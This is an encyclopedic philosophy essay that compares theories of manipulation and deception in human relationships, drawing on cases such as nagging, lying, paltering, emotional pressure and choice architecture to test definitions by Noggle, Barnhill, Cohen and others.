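# Manipulation and deception: steering what people do and steering what they believe

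## The two concepts and the other ways of influencing people

Manipulation and deception are ways of influencing people, and most people think that both call for an excuse. On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something false. Manipulation is harder to define. Writers on the subject commonly use the word for influence that steers a person improperly, without force and without honest argument. It need not involve a false belief. A teenager who nags for a new phone until a parent gives in has hidden nothing and told no lies. In practice the two often overlap, because giving someone a false belief is a useful way to change what they do.

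Augustine, Aquinas and Kant all wrote about lying, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), everyday manipulation got little attention of its own until recently. It came up mostly as a threat to consent, for instance when medical ethicists asked whether a patient had really agreed to an operation. Lawyers and regulators have since become interested in manipulation too, because of advertising, online platforms and "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to get people to choose better).

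The encyclopedia's entry opens with a case. Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving wants her to do X instead. He has already given her reasons for X, and they did not work. He is unwilling to force her. The entry lists ten things he might try next, among them these four:

- He exaggerates the advantages of X and plays down those of Y.
- He makes Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice (the common name is "gaslighting").
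- He nags her, continually, to do X.
- He makes it clear that if she does Y he will sulk or withdraw his friendship ("emotional blackmail").

People ordinarily call all four manipulation, yet they have little in common. The first two introduce an error into Tonya's thinking, while the last two can leave her beliefs accurate, as when she correctly believes that Irving will sulk. The entry also allows that the label can depend on details. Another of the tactics is to make Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y, which may not be manipulative if Y is seriously immoral.

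### Rational persuasion and coercion

Irving's tactics fall between rational persuasion, which he has already tried, and coercion, which he refuses to use. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) gives an example of each. Rick, a charity worker, asks Valerie for a donation and points out what he takes to be her moral reasons to help people in need. Cody threatens to kill Valerie unless she gives him her money. Both men want her to hand over money, but neither is trying to manipulate her.

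Rick is attempting rational persuasion, which means influencing someone by giving reasons that the persuader believes are good. He may be wrong about Valerie's obligations and still be persuading her rationally. If he privately thought his reasons were worthless and used them because they work on people like Valerie, that would not be rational persuasion.

Cody is attempting coercion. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and separates two types. Physical coercion acts on the body, as when someone pushes another person to the floor or locks them up. Volitional coercion works through the target's own decision. A robber, for example, makes handing over the money the way to avoid being killed, and the victim who hands it over is still acting sensibly. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, points out that coerced people do have alternatives, such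 as paying the fine, going to jail or trying to flee, but no *reasonable* one. Sunstein also notes that coercion usually has to be open, since a threat has no effect if the target never notices it.

In Kiener's account, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply. Whether a proposal does that depends on what it is compared with. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate, compared it with what would normally happen and with what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which for the slave is what morality requires, so he called the proposal a threat. Tonya would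 presumably prefer that the friendship carry on, so by Nozick's test Irving, the sulking friend, is threatening her.

So emotional blackmail must fall outside coercion for some reason other than the absence of a threat. One possible reason is that the pressure is too weak. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, reserve "coercion" for incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them, and a sulk is much weaker than that. This suggests a scale of pressure, with none at Rick's end, the maximum at Cody's, and nagging and sulking in between. Another possible reason is that the threat is legitimate. Some theorists hold that a proposal coerces only if it is morally illegitimate, and Irving is surely free to drop a friend. But this explanation is less secure, because some of those theorists also count it as illegitimate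 to tie a permissible act improperly to a demand. That is how they explain ordinary blackmail, and it is not obvious that emotional blackmail is any different.

The scale of pressure is a useful starting point, but it has two problems. Exaggerating the merits of X puts no pressure on Tonya, so the amount of pressure cannot be what makes it manipulative. Much harmless behaviour also lies between reasoning and threatening. Todd gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes his date will find him attractive, but not by reflecting carefully on the cologne. Few people would call him a manipulator, but he would be one if manipulation included every form of influence other than persuasion and coercion.

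Philosophers of free will use "manipulation" to mean something more drastic, such as brainwashing, neural engineering or supernatural interference that reprograms all or most of a person's mind. The encyclopedia calls this "global" manipulation. These philosophers ask whether a person manipulated in this way could be free or responsible, which is a separate question from whether it is wrong to nag someone.

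### What it takes to deceive someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deception as, roughly, intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

The traditional definition of deception requires *intention*. For example, Steffi believes that there is a talk about the philosopher David Lewis and the Christians. She tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", and he concludes that it is about C. S. Lewis. Steffi has caused Paul to have a false belief, but because she didn't mean to, the definition counts this as misleading him, not deceiving him. This requirement also excludes mere appearances, such as a white object that looks red in a certain light.

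A variant of the story illustrates the clause about *the deceiver's own view*. Steffi mistakenly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday. She tells Paul so, and he believes her. This time she intends him to have the belief he ends up with, but she still has not deceived him, because she believes it too.

The belief must also *be false*. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, but Gris is in fact in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta did not deceive them about where Gris was, because what they came to believe was true.

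The last part is *causation*. If Paul had picked up his error from a badly worded poster, and Steffi had noticed and kept quiet, she would not have caused his false belief. Some philosophers would widen the definition to cover her silence. Others would loosen different parts. *Functional Analysis of Human Deception* replaces the intention with the function of the behaviour. For Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, it is enough that the deceiver is not convinced the belief is correct.

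### Lies, misleading truths and silence

A person can lie without deceiving anyone, or deceive without lying, though people often use the two words interchangeably. On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it.

First, unlike lying, deception doesn't require a statement. In Kant's example, someone packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. An unmarried person might similarly wear a wedding ring to appear married. If others draw the wrong conclusion, they have been deceived without being lied to.

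Second, a lie can fail to deceive, because deception requires that someone end up with a false belief. If Sophie lies to Nicole by saying she got no homework today, and Nicole does not believe her, Sophie has not deceived her. Ibbieta also lied to his interrogators, even though his statement turned out to be true.

A person can also mislead someone by telling the truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying, John asks his partner Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but Mary had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such an answer a *palter*. It is not a lie, because Mary believes what she says. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, it is a deception, and he is no better informed than if she had lied. Sunstein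 gives a commercial example in which a seller states that an airline ticket costs "just $199" and leaves out the fees that bring it to $299.

Keeping someone ignorant is another way of influencing them. If a man hides a section of the newspaper so that his wife will not learn of an earthquake abroad, she lacks a true belief she would otherwise have had, but she has not acquired a false one. The encyclopedia similarly distinguishes a person who has no idea which city is the capital of Estonia from one who thinks it is Riga. In an influential 1977 paper, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count the newspaper case as a "negative" kind of deception, but on the traditional definition the wife is only ignorant, not deceived. The distinction depends on what the target ends up believing, and the difference can be small in practice. The airline seller also withholds information, but the customer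 ends up falsely believing that the total price is $199.

### Attempt and success, immediate effect and further aim

Sophie's failed lie shows why it matters whether a word implies success. "Deceive" does, while "lie" does not. Theorists disagree about "coerce". Kiener reports that most of them think coercion occurs only if the victim gives in because of the threat. On this view, a robber has not coerced a victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. Others treat coercion as a technique that a person can use without success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes two aspects of the concept that fit this disagreement fairly well: a technique that coercers use, and a kind of reason why the people they coerce do what they do.

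"Manipulate" has the same ambiguity. If Irving nags Tonya for a week and she cheerfully does Y, it is natural to say that he behaved manipulatively but odd to say that he manipulated her. In one of the earliest analyses (1978), the philosopher Joel Rudinow avoided the ambiguity by defining only *attempts* to manipulate, which he took to be, roughly, attempts to influence a person's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. A fair comparison of manipulation with deception has to compare attempts with attempts or successes with successes, because setting a failed nag beside a successful lie would make the two concepts look more different than they are.

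A second distinction is between the immediate effect of an influence on its target and the influencer's further aim. Suppose Irving tells Tonya that X pays twice as much as it really does. The immediate effect he wants is a false belief about the pay, and his further aim is that she do X. Tonya believes him but does Y anyway, because she has promised a friend. Irving's plan has failed, but he has still deceived her, because the deception was complete once she believed him.

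Rudinow has a case with the same structure, which Todd adapts. A man stands at a fork in the road and sends people who want to go to Pinsk towards Minsk, because he gets a dollar for every car that ends up there. If a driver believes him but breaks down after a mile, the driver has still been deceived, but the man isn't paid because the car never reaches Minsk.

People often deceive others without trying to get them to do anything. Sunstein recalls that his mother, having just learned from the doctor that his father had an untreatable brain tumour, went into the hospital room and announced that the tests had found nothing serious. Nothing in the story suggests that she wanted her husband to do anything. People can also influence what someone does without giving them a false belief. In the philosopher Thomas Carson's example, a student who has cheated denies it to a dean who, as the student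 knows, is already sure of his guilt. Because the dean punishes only students who confess, the student avoids punishment without deceiving anyone.

Nagging, unlike lying, seems to be *action-guiding*, meaning that it succeeds only if the target chooses or acts in a certain way. If Irving nags Tonya to do X and she ends up tired and irritated but no closer to doing it, his nagging hasn't worked. Liars very often want their target to act too, but a lie can succeed without the action. It does not follow that deception and manipulation differ only in what they need to succeed, a belief for deception and a choice for manipulation.

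### End point or method

That tempting thought has support in the literature. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, introduces manipulation as a way to bring people to do what they had no inclination to do at the outset. But as Noggle also says, that makes it one form of power among several, alongside force, coercion and rational persuasion. Rick and Cody were after an action as well. An end point in action might separate manipulation from deception, then, but it cannot separate manipulation from everything else. Nor does adding deception to the action seem to be enough. The man at the fork in the road uses a falsehood to steer drivers to Minsk, and Todd and Rudinow both judge that he is not manipulating them. (They disagree about why.)

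Perhaps the difference is in the method, although methods of manipulation vary widely. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." Shlomo Cohen uses method even to distinguish manipulation from deception. He compares how the target comes to hold a false belief and leaves action out of the comparison. In another of Rudinow's cases, which Noggle discusses, a man called Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. The admitting officer refuses. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him, and he does it. The police talk him down, believe that he is a danger to himself and bring him back for observation, and he is admitted. Smith influenced the police by changing what they believed. The admitting officer had heard the whole plan in advance and believed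 nothing false about it, but Smith left him no workable way to refuse. Rudinow thought it beyond question that Smith had manipulated them all.

A case like that can make it seem that no single criterion will work, and Todd takes seriously the possibility that "manipulation" is a family-resemblance term, whose cases are alike in various ways but share no one feature. Is manipulation distinguished by ending in action, by its method, or by neither?

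## How an influence reaches a choice

Methods of influence differ in which part of a decision they change. Suppose that Ines owns a bicycle worth 1,000, and Bruno offers to insure it against theft for a year at a price of 30. Ines considers only average costs, so she buys the policy only if refusing it would cost her more than 30 on average. The true risk of theft is 1%, so refusing costs her an average of 10 (1% of 1,000), and she turns him down. Bruno might then try to change her decision in one of the following ways.

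| What Bruno does | Cost of buying | Cost of refusing, as Ines sees it | Does she believe anything false? | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 30 | 10 | No | No |
| Tells her the risk is 5% | 30 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Nags her, which is as bad for her as losing 25 | 30 | 10 + 25 = 35 | No | Yes |
| Tells her the risk is 2% | 30 | 20 | Yes | No |

The 5% lie and the nagging both get Ines to buy. The lie makes her believe refusing is worse than it is, while the nagging actually makes it worse, because Bruno will keep it up until she buys. The 2% lie deceives her too, but 20 is still less than 30, so she refuses, as she would have anyway. With these numbers, a lie has to put the risk above 3% to change her decision, and nagging has to make refusing worse for her by more than 20.

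Bruno could also keep Ines from making the comparison. If he takes orders online, he can tick the insurance box in advance, far down a long form, and hope that she doesn't notice. Or he could leave her alone and persuade her cycling club to charge uninsured members 25 a year. Philosophers have based accounts of manipulation on most of these routes, and each account fits some cases much better than others.

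### Bypassing reason

On the account that Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, considers the most popular, manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts the target's rational decision-making. To bypass reason, in the strictest sense, is to produce behaviour without any input from deliberation. The usual illustration is subliminal advertising as people imagine it: a message to drink Coke flashes by too fast to notice, and the audience goes out and buys Coke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subliminal messages almost certainly don't work that well, and none of Irving's tactics would qualify either, since Tonya goes on deliberating through all of them. (Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, defends a rival account of his own. He is a party to the dispute that the entry surveys, though on this point it is hard to disagree with him.)

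On a looser reading, manipulation is any influence that works other than by giving reasons. This is far too broad, since it includes wearing cologne on a date. Cohen argues that it would even make all speech manipulative. A listener can tell whether "Go on, do as you said!" is a command, a plea or a cynical remark only from the speaker's manner, and manner is not a reason.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) proposed a more workable version. They define manipulation as *hidden* influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The influence changes how the options look to her, and because she doesn't notice the change, she acts on it without asking whether to resist it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear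 of a 10% fatality rate. A patient who agrees knows what number she heard, but not that the wording affected her. Bruno's ticked box also counts if it is hard enough to find. Covertness would also explain why people associate manipulation with a loss of autonomy, since nobody can reflect critically on an influence they haven't noticed.

Much manipulation is done openly, however. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who doesn't want his daughter Janice to take a trip to Brazil she has booked. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels, though she may see exactly what he is doing. Barnhill concludes that manipulators often hide what they are doing because it makes success more likely, but that hiding it isn't what makes them manipulators.

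Bělohrad (2019) argues in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Shakespeare's Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him, fits this account well. But Mike has no secret intention, and neither does a teenager who nags for a phone. Gregory Whitfield (2020) requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions. Even this weaker condition doesn't seem to fit the teenager, whose whole method is to repeat the demand.

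The word "subverts" covers influence that engages a person's reasoning and damages it. A case from Moti Gorin, quoted by Cohen, challenges this idea. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that he would have no reason to go on living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, collects the most powerful arguments for atheism and presents them to him. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and takes his own life, as James intended. James manipulated Jacques through his reasoning, even though nothing went wrong with that reasoning.

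Gorin concluded that manipulators deliberately fail to *track* reasons. On his definition, people who influence someone without coercion manipulate them if any one of these conditions holds:

- They believe that the target lacks sufficient reason to comply.
- They believe that the target has sufficient reason, but it isn't what motivates them.
- It does motivate them, but they deliberately get the target to comply for some other reason.
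- They use a means, such as background music, that doesn't reliably track reasons at all.

James meets the second condition at least, since he is after the money. Cohen thinks that the definition is both too wide and too narrow. A friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons, and it isn't manipulative. On the other side is Michael, who gives Rachel excellent career advice because it is excellent. He intends to follow the same advice himself, but he knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he talks about it in a flat voice to keep her from guessing. Cohen counts this as manipulation that Gorin's conditions do not capture. (Gorin could perhaps answer that the flat voice is itself a means that doesn't track reasons. But if he does, he is relying on the condition that also catches the pat on the shoulder.)

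### Trickery through belief, desire or emotion

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) explains manipulation by the state it is meant to leave its target in. He compares the manipulator to someone adjusting the levers of a machine. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should fit what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Noggle defines manipulative action as the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions "to fall short of these ideals." The target may still reason flawlessly from the faulty belief, desire or emotion that results.

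Bruno's 5% lie influences Ines through belief in the simplest way, since she calculates correctly from a false number. His 2% lie also counts as manipulative on this definition, which does not require the target's choice to change. Iago also works through belief, but with more skill. He hints, raises suspicions, and leads Othello to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence of his wife's infidelity.

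For desire, Noggle retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They gave him a desire he had no reason for, without changing his beliefs. In the example for emotion, Jack and his partner Jill are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays. Jack reminds her that her employer may soon lay people off, which is a real possibility but irrelevant to the decision, so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him.

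A strength of this account is that it can separate good appeals to emotion from bad ones. Barnhill pairs Janice's cancelled holiday with a case in which Janice has embezzled money from her company. Mike again talks to her until she feels guilty, and she returns the money. The trickery account explains why he isn't manipulating her: guilt is the right thing to feel about embezzlement. Barnhill also judges that baking cookies before showing a house to buyers is manipulative, but putting fresh cookies in a bakery's open window is not. The trickery account suggests that this is because the smell of cookies is relevant to whether to buy cookies, but not to whether to buy a house.

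Accounts differ on whose ideals count. In 1996 Noggle used the manipulator's view of them, just as the traditional definition of deception uses the deceiver's view of the truth. Others, such as Jason Hanna, prefer to ask whether the resulting state is actually faulty. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this question.

Barnhill mainly objects that Noggle's definition is too broad. She imagines two scenes in which an adviser wants President George W. Bush to approve some harsh policies. In one, the adviser flatters Bush's image of himself as a man who makes tough decisions. In the other, the adviser tells him that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected. Barnhill calls only the flattery manipulation. A president who approves torture to win an election is surely falling short of some ideal, but the adviser has appealed to his self-interest. Her 2014 definition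 therefore adds that the target falls short in ways "typically not in her self-interest", or likely not to be in her interest in the context. The word "typically" lets the definition cover a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine, which Barnhill also counts as manipulation. Giving in to flirtation is often bad for people, even though it is good for this patient.

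Open pressure is harder to explain as the result of a faulty belief, desire or emotion. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife Carola to eat the food he has made for her or he will hurt himself. If Carola eats the food because she believes him, she may be right about what he will do, and it is fitting for her to fear it.

Noggle tries to explain one tactic of this kind in his 1996 paper. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks. Noggle says that Hansel is trying to make his preference seem more relevant to her than it is. Some sulking may work that way, but the explanation would not cover a case where Gretel gives Hansel's preference exactly the weight it deserves and goes to the restaurant he wants because a sulky dinner would be unpleasant.

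Cohen adds a case that involves no threat. A shrewd beggar follows a family until they go into a shop that sells expensive chocolates, and only then asks for money. The father already has his hand in his pocket, his children are watching, and the chocolates look extravagant beside the beggar's need. He gives, which is in keeping with his values. Cohen says the beggar has manipulated him without making him fall short of any ideal. Whether Cohen is right seems to depend on how the father's embarrassment affects him. If it only reminds him of something he cares about, the case is a counterexample to Noggle's account, but if it makes him give more than he would think right on reflection, Noggle can say that he did fall short of an ideal.

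### Pressure

In Mark and Carola's case, the natural explanation is that he has made it hard for her to refuse. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early account of this kind in their 1986 book on informed consent. In one of their examples, a doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but is intimidated and agrees to take it to have a better relationship with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly so. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases between rational persuasion and coercion, and call them manipulation.

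The influencer attaches a bad consequence to refusing, makes sure the target knows about it, and waits for her to comply to avoid it. Unlike trickery, this usually works only if the target understands her situation correctly. Bruno's nagging, for example, would have no effect if Ines didn't notice it.

Pressure cannot explain the ticked box. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most writers who discuss manipulative pressure hold that non-coercive pressure is enough to make an influence manipulative, but allow that manipulation also takes other forms.

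Even that more modest claim has difficulties. Cohen imagines a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a frivolous rich man who offers you a million dollars for them. You might well find the million harder to resist, but the threat is the coercive one. Cohen also notes that "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" can be an honest reminder of the consequences, manipulative pressure or an outright threat, depending on the relationship and on how the speaker says it. So the amount of pressure and the words that convey it aren't enough to tell whether someone is manipulating. Klenk complains that nobody has yet provided the missing analysis, and that it remains unclear what happens in, for example, a case of peer pressure.

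### Changing the situation

A manipulator can also change the circumstances in which the target chooses and leave her mind alone. Barnhill's example is a couple who disagree about a family camping trip. During the discussion, the partner who wants to go calls out to the children, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other partner agrees to go rather than disappoint them. Barnhill calls this manipulating a *situation*. The manipulator changes the facts so that the response he wants becomes the right one, and the target responds well to them.

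Smith, the malingerer in Rudinow's water tower story, used two routes at once. He tricked the police, and he changed the situation for the admitting officer, who knew the plan.

In 1996, Noggle hesitated to call this manipulation. He thought "maneuvering" might be a better word, and compared it to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. Cohen replies that this goes against common usage and leaves out the arrangement of choices, which is a large part of the current debate. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level. Noggle later included such cases by treating them as trickery, because the customer gives weight to the salad's position, which is unimportant. Cohen finds this unconvincing, because someone with a short lunch break who takes the salad in front of him is using his time sensibly.

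Changing the situation cannot be enough to count as manipulation. A shop that halves its prices makes it sensible to buy things that were not worth buying the day before, and nobody objects. The charge by Ines's cycling club changes her sums exactly as the nagging does, since refusing comes to 10 + 25 = 35 either way. Bruno's lobbying looks like ordinary business if the club has good reasons to want insured members, but it looks much more like Smith's scheme if he talked the club into the charge only to corner Ines.

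### Joining the routes with "or"

The obvious response to this variety is that manipulation takes more than one form. Rudinow's definition allows two, deception and playing on a supposed weakness. His first version also listed pressure separately, but he dropped it because he decided that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

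This definition clearly covers the 5% lie. It covers the nagging only if Bruno thinks Ines has a weakness, such as not being able to bear pestering. If she just has better things to do than listen to him, the definition doesn't seem to cover what he does. It is also not obvious what weakness Smith found in the admitting officer, unless a duty to admit people who seem to be in danger counts as one, in which case it is hard to say what wouldn't count.

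Patricia Greenspan combines the routes differently, describing manipulation as partly coercion and partly deception. Many manipulators use both, as when someone applies peer pressure and exaggerates how much the target's friends will disapprove. But Bruno's lie involves no pressure, and his nagging involves no deception. Sapir Handelman suggests something like a map, with one dimension running from rational persuasion towards lying, another running towards coercion, and a third for the degree of control. Such a map can include all the cases, but it doesn't explain why the single word "manipulation" should cover those in the middle.

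The same complaint applies to any definition with an "or" in it. Deceiving people and wearing them down look quite different. If both are manipulation, defining it as one or the other doesn't explain what they have in common. There may be no common feature, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends concluding this only reluctantly, after a serious search. Noggle has carried out the most developed search so far.

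### Is giving in to pressure a mistake?

Noggle proposes in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that the routes all work by getting the target to make a mistake, an idea he developed into the "Mistake Account" in a 2025 book. In trickery the mistake is a faulty mental state, and in manipulative pressure it is *akrasia*, acting against one's own judgement of what is best, as people do when they give in to temptation. Such pressure makes refusal unpleasant for the moment without making compliance the better option, and the target gives in although she judges that she would do better to hold out.

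The idea works well for one version of Bruno's nagging. Suppose it bothers Ines only a little, so that putting up with it is as bad as losing 5. Refusing is then as bad as losing 10 + 5 = 15, while buying still costs 30. She knows this and thinks, "I should just ignore him," but she buys the policy to make him stop. She ends up 15 worse off than if she had followed her own judgement, and it is natural to call that a mistake. Michael Cholbi's work on manipulation points to another way this can happen, in which a long struggle wears down the target's resistance to temptation and she forms an intention that doesn't reflect her considered values.

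In the original version, however, the nagging costs Ines 25, which raises the cost of refusing from 10 to 35. Buying costs her 30, and she buys because she has worked out that this saves her 5. She has no false belief or misplaced emotion, and she does what she judges best. Bruno's nagging has made her worse off, but she has made no mistake, so he has not manipulated her if manipulation has to induce one.

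A defender of the Mistake Account could accept that result and say that Bruno has changed her situation, or driven a hard bargain. But it would be odd for Bruno's nagging to stop being manipulation as it gets worse, from 5 to 25, long before it becomes anything like coercion. Nagging is a standard example of manipulation and is on Noggle's own list of Irving's tactics. Most people would call it manipulation without knowing the target's exact calculations.

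Another defence is that Ines is being short-sighted, but this shows at most that yielding to nagging is a mistake more often than it seems. By giving in, she teaches Bruno that nagging works, and he may come back next month to sell her a policy for her phone. That risk could well make buying the worse choice. If she sees this and buys anyway, she is acting against her better judgement, and if she hasn't thought of it, she has made a different kind of mistake. But she may have thought of it and concluded, correctly, that she will never see him again.

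Cohen objects to Noggle on similar grounds, using Barnhill's camping trip. The reluctant partner is under pressure, understands exactly what is happening, and decides, perhaps wisely, not to upset the children. Cohen considers this a clear case of manipulative pressure without a mistake. The objection has a weakness, because Noggle might follow Barnhill, who put the camping trip in a separate class and admitted that she had no single account of manipulating people and manipulating situations.

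Cohen's next case avoids this problem. You always take a long time over decisions, and you are hesitating between two options, one of which is clearly better by your own standards. A friend knows you will end up choosing it but worries that the chance might disappear, so she rushes and prods you until you shout that you'll take it. The friend got you to decide by agitating you, and you chose the option you consider best. Cohen sees neither a mistake nor akrasia here. Noggle could say that you chose for the wrong reason, to get some peace. But that mistake isn't akrasia, so he would have to change his explanation of pressure.

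Cohen also questions whether giving in is a mistake, even when the pressure is out of proportion to what is at stake. People are under constant social pressure, and he thinks it is healthy to be somewhat swayable, partly because others may see things that one doesn't and be unable to explain them at the moment. He sees this as a disposition people acquire, not the result of a calculation like the one Ines makes. His point is fair for families and friends, but it seems less persuasive for a salesman, whose insistence is poor evidence that a customer needs insurance.

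The Mistake Account explains pressure well when the target overreacts to it, but badly when she responds sensibly to a cost that the manipulator has created. Nobody seems to have counted how often each happens, and a count would not settle the matter, since a definition has to cover uncommon cases too. Noggle himself writes in the encyclopedia entry that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will prove convincing, and he refers readers to Cohen's criticism. De Marco and Davies have since announced a debate between Noggle and Cohen in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*. Each sets out his view and replies to the other in an issue of the journal scheduled for September 2026, and four other authors are to comment in March 2027.

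### A cluster in place of a definition

Cohen's own proposal is to stop looking for a feature that all manipulation shares. He treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, one that depends on a set of criteria none of which is necessary. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, gives ten:

- the kind of intention
- the intensity of the intention
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
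- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- how little one would expect such influence in the circumstances

The more of these features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. Iago scores highly on nearly all of them. Bruno's nagging is quite transparent, and in the version where Ines does her sums it doesn't subvert her reasoning. But he is acting for his own benefit, and if he has noticed that she can't stand pestering, he is exploiting a vulnerability. So his nagging is a less typical case of manipulation, and it no longer matters very much whether she made a mistake. Where the nagging costs her 5 and she gives in against her judgement, it is a somewhat more typical case.

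*Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen 2025) connects these criteria, which could otherwise seem arbitrary, through an image Cohen calls "mechanification". To see an influence as manipulation is to see one person as operating another like a machine. Noggle (1996) used a similar image, of levers, to introduce a definition, whereas Cohen treats the metaphor as part of the concept itself. Argument usually comes mixed with other kinds of influence, and as the details of a case gradually change, people reach a point where they begin to see it as manipulation. No formula fixes that point in advance, because the criteria can combine in countless ways.

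Felicia Ackerman had made a similar suggestion in 1995, arguing that no single feature of manipulation, such as deceptiveness, shrewdness or pressure, is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill found the idea tempting and joked that when her audience raised seventeen counterexamples to her own definition, she would reply that manipulation is a vague concept of the kind Ackerman described.

A view like Cohen's is hard to refute with a counterexample, and for the same reason it gives little help when people disagree. Suppose Bruno says he was only being persistent, and Ines says he manipulated her. A good definition, if there were one, would tell them which fact to look for. The cluster view gives them ten things to discuss and allows that they may still disagree afterwards. Cohen expects some such disagreement and regards it as legitimate. The lack of a definition may not matter much in practice.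 Barnhill has since argued that in applied ethics it is often better to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. Ines could then complain that Bruno wouldn't leave her alone until she gave in, without calling it manipulation.

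## Whether manipulation must aim at action

None of the ten criteria on Cohen's list requires the target to do anything. This is a little surprising, because in almost every case so far, someone tries to get someone else to act. Bruno wants Ines to buy a policy, Mike wants Janice to cancel her trip, and Smith wants a clinic to admit him. Perhaps the list leaves out what these cases have in common.

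This section tests the thesis that an influence is manipulative only if it is aimed at what the target chooses or does. This is only a necessary condition, so the thesis does not imply that robbers and honest fundraisers manipulate anyone. The condition concerns the influencer's aim, so Irving's nagging meets it even if Tonya ignores him. Trying to stop someone from doing something meets it too.

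The thesis that manipulation must aim at action has a strong form and a weak form. On the strong form, the influencer must be trying to get the target to do a particular thing. On the weak form, it is enough to try to make the target disposed to choose in certain ways. If Irving works on Tonya's feelings so that she will generally go along with him, but has no particular act in mind, he meets only the weak condition.

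### The end points that definitions name

Few writers discuss the question directly, but definitions of manipulation usually state what the manipulator is trying to change. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, lists four such things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition and most of the others below.

| Definition | What the manipulator tries to change |
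|---|---|
| Rudinow (1978) | the target's behaviour |
| Noggle (2021) | what the target does |
| Whitfield | what the target wills, prefers, intends or does |
| Raz (1988) | how the target reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals |
| Noggle (1996) | the target's beliefs, desires or emotions |
| Barnhill (2014) | the target's beliefs, desires or emotions |
| Klenk (2022) | what the target does, thinks or feels |

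Only Rudinow's definition and Noggle's later one match the strong form. Raz's and Whitfield's are closer to the weak form, since someone who has come to prefer a thing is disposed to choose it, even if the chance never arises. Whitfield also mentions altering citizens' beliefs in his abstract, but not in his definition. Barnhill's definition and Noggle's earlier one don't mention action, and action is one of three possibilities in Klenk's.

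Noggle appears on both sides, which suggests that the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. In 2021 he was writing about politics, and he started from Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Power in this sense always ends in action, so if manipulation is a form of power, it does too. (This argument is only as good as Dahl's definition. Someone who could make people believe and feel whatever he liked would presumably have power over them, even if he never used it to make them act.)

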